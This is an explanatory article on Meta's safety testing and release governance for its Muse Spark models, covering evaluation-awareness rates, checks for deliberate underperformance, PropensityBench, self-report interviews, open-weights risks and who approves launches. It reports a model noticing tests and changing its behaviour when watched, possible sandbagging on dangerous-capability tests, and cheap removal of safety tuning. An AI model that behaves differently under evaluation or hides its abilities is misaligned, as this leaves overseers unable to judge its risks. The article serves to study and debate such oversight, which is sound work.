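Meta looked into this and found that Muse Spark's outputs mentioned a possible test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. Awareness of being tested seemed to change the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. Meta says none of these measured dangerous abilities or informed the launch decision. Most used materials that were already public, so Muse Spark may have recognised some of them from its training data.

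These results are fairly reassuring about Muse Spark, but researchers can't easily detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone couldn't rule this out.

Deliberate underperformance by Muse Spark would matter more for its moderate ratings on cyberattacks and loss of control than for its biological rating, because the moderate ratings depended much more on the model doing badly. If it had hidden some of its biological knowledge, Meta's decision would have changed little, because Meta had already rated that risk high and added safeguards. Meta checked for deliberate underperformance on its tests of dangerous abilities and didn't find sufficient evidence of it.

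Before the launch, MSL also tested the model with PropensityBench, which puts models in realistic high-stakes situations. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes it as a joint project of the university and Scale AI. Meta owns almost half of Scale, so PropensityBench isn't entirely independent of Meta. Apollo and the university provided evidence for Wang and the Director to weigh, but the framework gave them no formal power over the release.

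### Later models, and the return to open weights

Meta has assessed several later versions of Muse Spark. One of them, Muse Spark Contemplating, has several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that this extra reasoning didn't change the risk ratings. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presents it as a model for agentic tasks, with large improvements in using tools and computers. Weaknesses that Meta had treated in April as a future problem were therefore more urgent by July.

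The July report also describes interviews in which Meta asked the model about its training and deployment, and tests of whether it would acknowledge earlier misbehaviour. Such interviews may give researchers useful clues, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it will do.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the first Muse Spark was closed, but that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models. Meta hadn't tested whether that first version would be safe to release openly. Its assessment assumed users had no access to the weights, so testers didn't examine what someone could do by training the model to be harmful.

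Zuckerberg made a broader case for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warns against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. The essay appeared on 10 August, according to *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026). On the same day Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes as optimised for agents that are always running.

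His argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If everyone has a model that finds software flaws, companies can use it to repair their programs before criminals attack. Biological weapons are different, because one group could release a pathogen long before everyone else had a vaccine, even if they all had the same model. A balance of power also doesn't help much if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

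This philosophy didn't automatically settle whether Meta would open a model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin points out that the European Union's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, so opening the weights wouldn't free Meta from all the EU's rules.

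In October Meta released the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). This was a much harder safety decision than the one in April. The first Muse Spark was high-risk without its safeguards, many of which worked only because Meta hosted the model, and version 1.2 was probably at least as capable.

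The April framework accounts for this. For an open release, testers must consider attackers who can train the model further. They should also train it on dangerous subjects themselves to estimate how capable it could become. This is a major improvement on the published Llama 3 studies, which didn't mention such a test.

Meta wrote that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training and that the model met the thresholds for release. But researchers removed Llama 3's safety tuning for a few dollars, and Meta supplied software for further training of Muse Spark Open on the day it came out. Meta may have made the new tuning harder to undo, removed some dangerous knowledge from the model, or decided that the model wouldn't contribute substantially to an attack even with its safety tuning removed. In the launch announcement, Meta doesn't explain which of these made an open release acceptable.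 It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

Meta wrote that it had assessed Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may be a new version of the April policy or just a new name for it. If it is a new version, the thresholds and the people who apply them may also have changed.

### Should the head of the lab approve its safety?

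The main objection to Meta's arrangement is that Wang judges his own work. He leads TBD Lab, and Zuckerberg hired him to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If he delays a model, much of the harm falls on him, because his lab looks slow and its competitors move ahead. Releasing a model too early is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any one case, and other people would suffer most of the harm if it did. Even a careful person in that position might find it easier to believe test results that allow a launch.

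The Director of Alignment and Risk is closer to the evidence but depends on Wang for resources. Meta requires Wang to provide enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment. This commitment is useful, but he and the Director would normally judge what is enough. The Director also has no published job protection like that of Meta's chief privacy officer for product.

Meta's arrangement has advantages over the unnamed leadership team it replaced. Wang can't plausibly claim that a Muse release was somebody else's decision, whereas a committee can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels much of it. He can also act on bad results immediately by ordering more safety tuning or cancelling a training run, while a separate safety department might have to negotiate for months. His public warnings about superintelligence suggest that he takes at least some of these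 risks seriously.

Naming who is responsible for a release is most useful when people can examine the decision. The preparedness reports partly allow this. Meta published the 47.7% result and the 50% limit, so outsiders can argue that the limit is too high. They couldn't do this for Llama 4 because Meta didn't publish the equivalent figures.

But this kind of responsibility works mostly after a decision, when critics can blame the person who made it. That is poor protection against a catastrophe, especially with open weights, which Meta can't recall. Meta could keep Wang responsible for releases and also require someone outside his division to agree before it released any model that would be high-risk without safeguards. This would add some delay, and the second person might know less about the technology or object for unrelated reasons. Limiting the requirement to the most dangerous models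 would reduce these problems.

Zuckerberg may be considering something like this. His August essay proposes AI safety governance with an independent board, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026). Such a board would answer much of the objection to Wang approving his own models if it could delay a release and had its own experts to question MSL's tests, but not if it could only read reports and offer advice.
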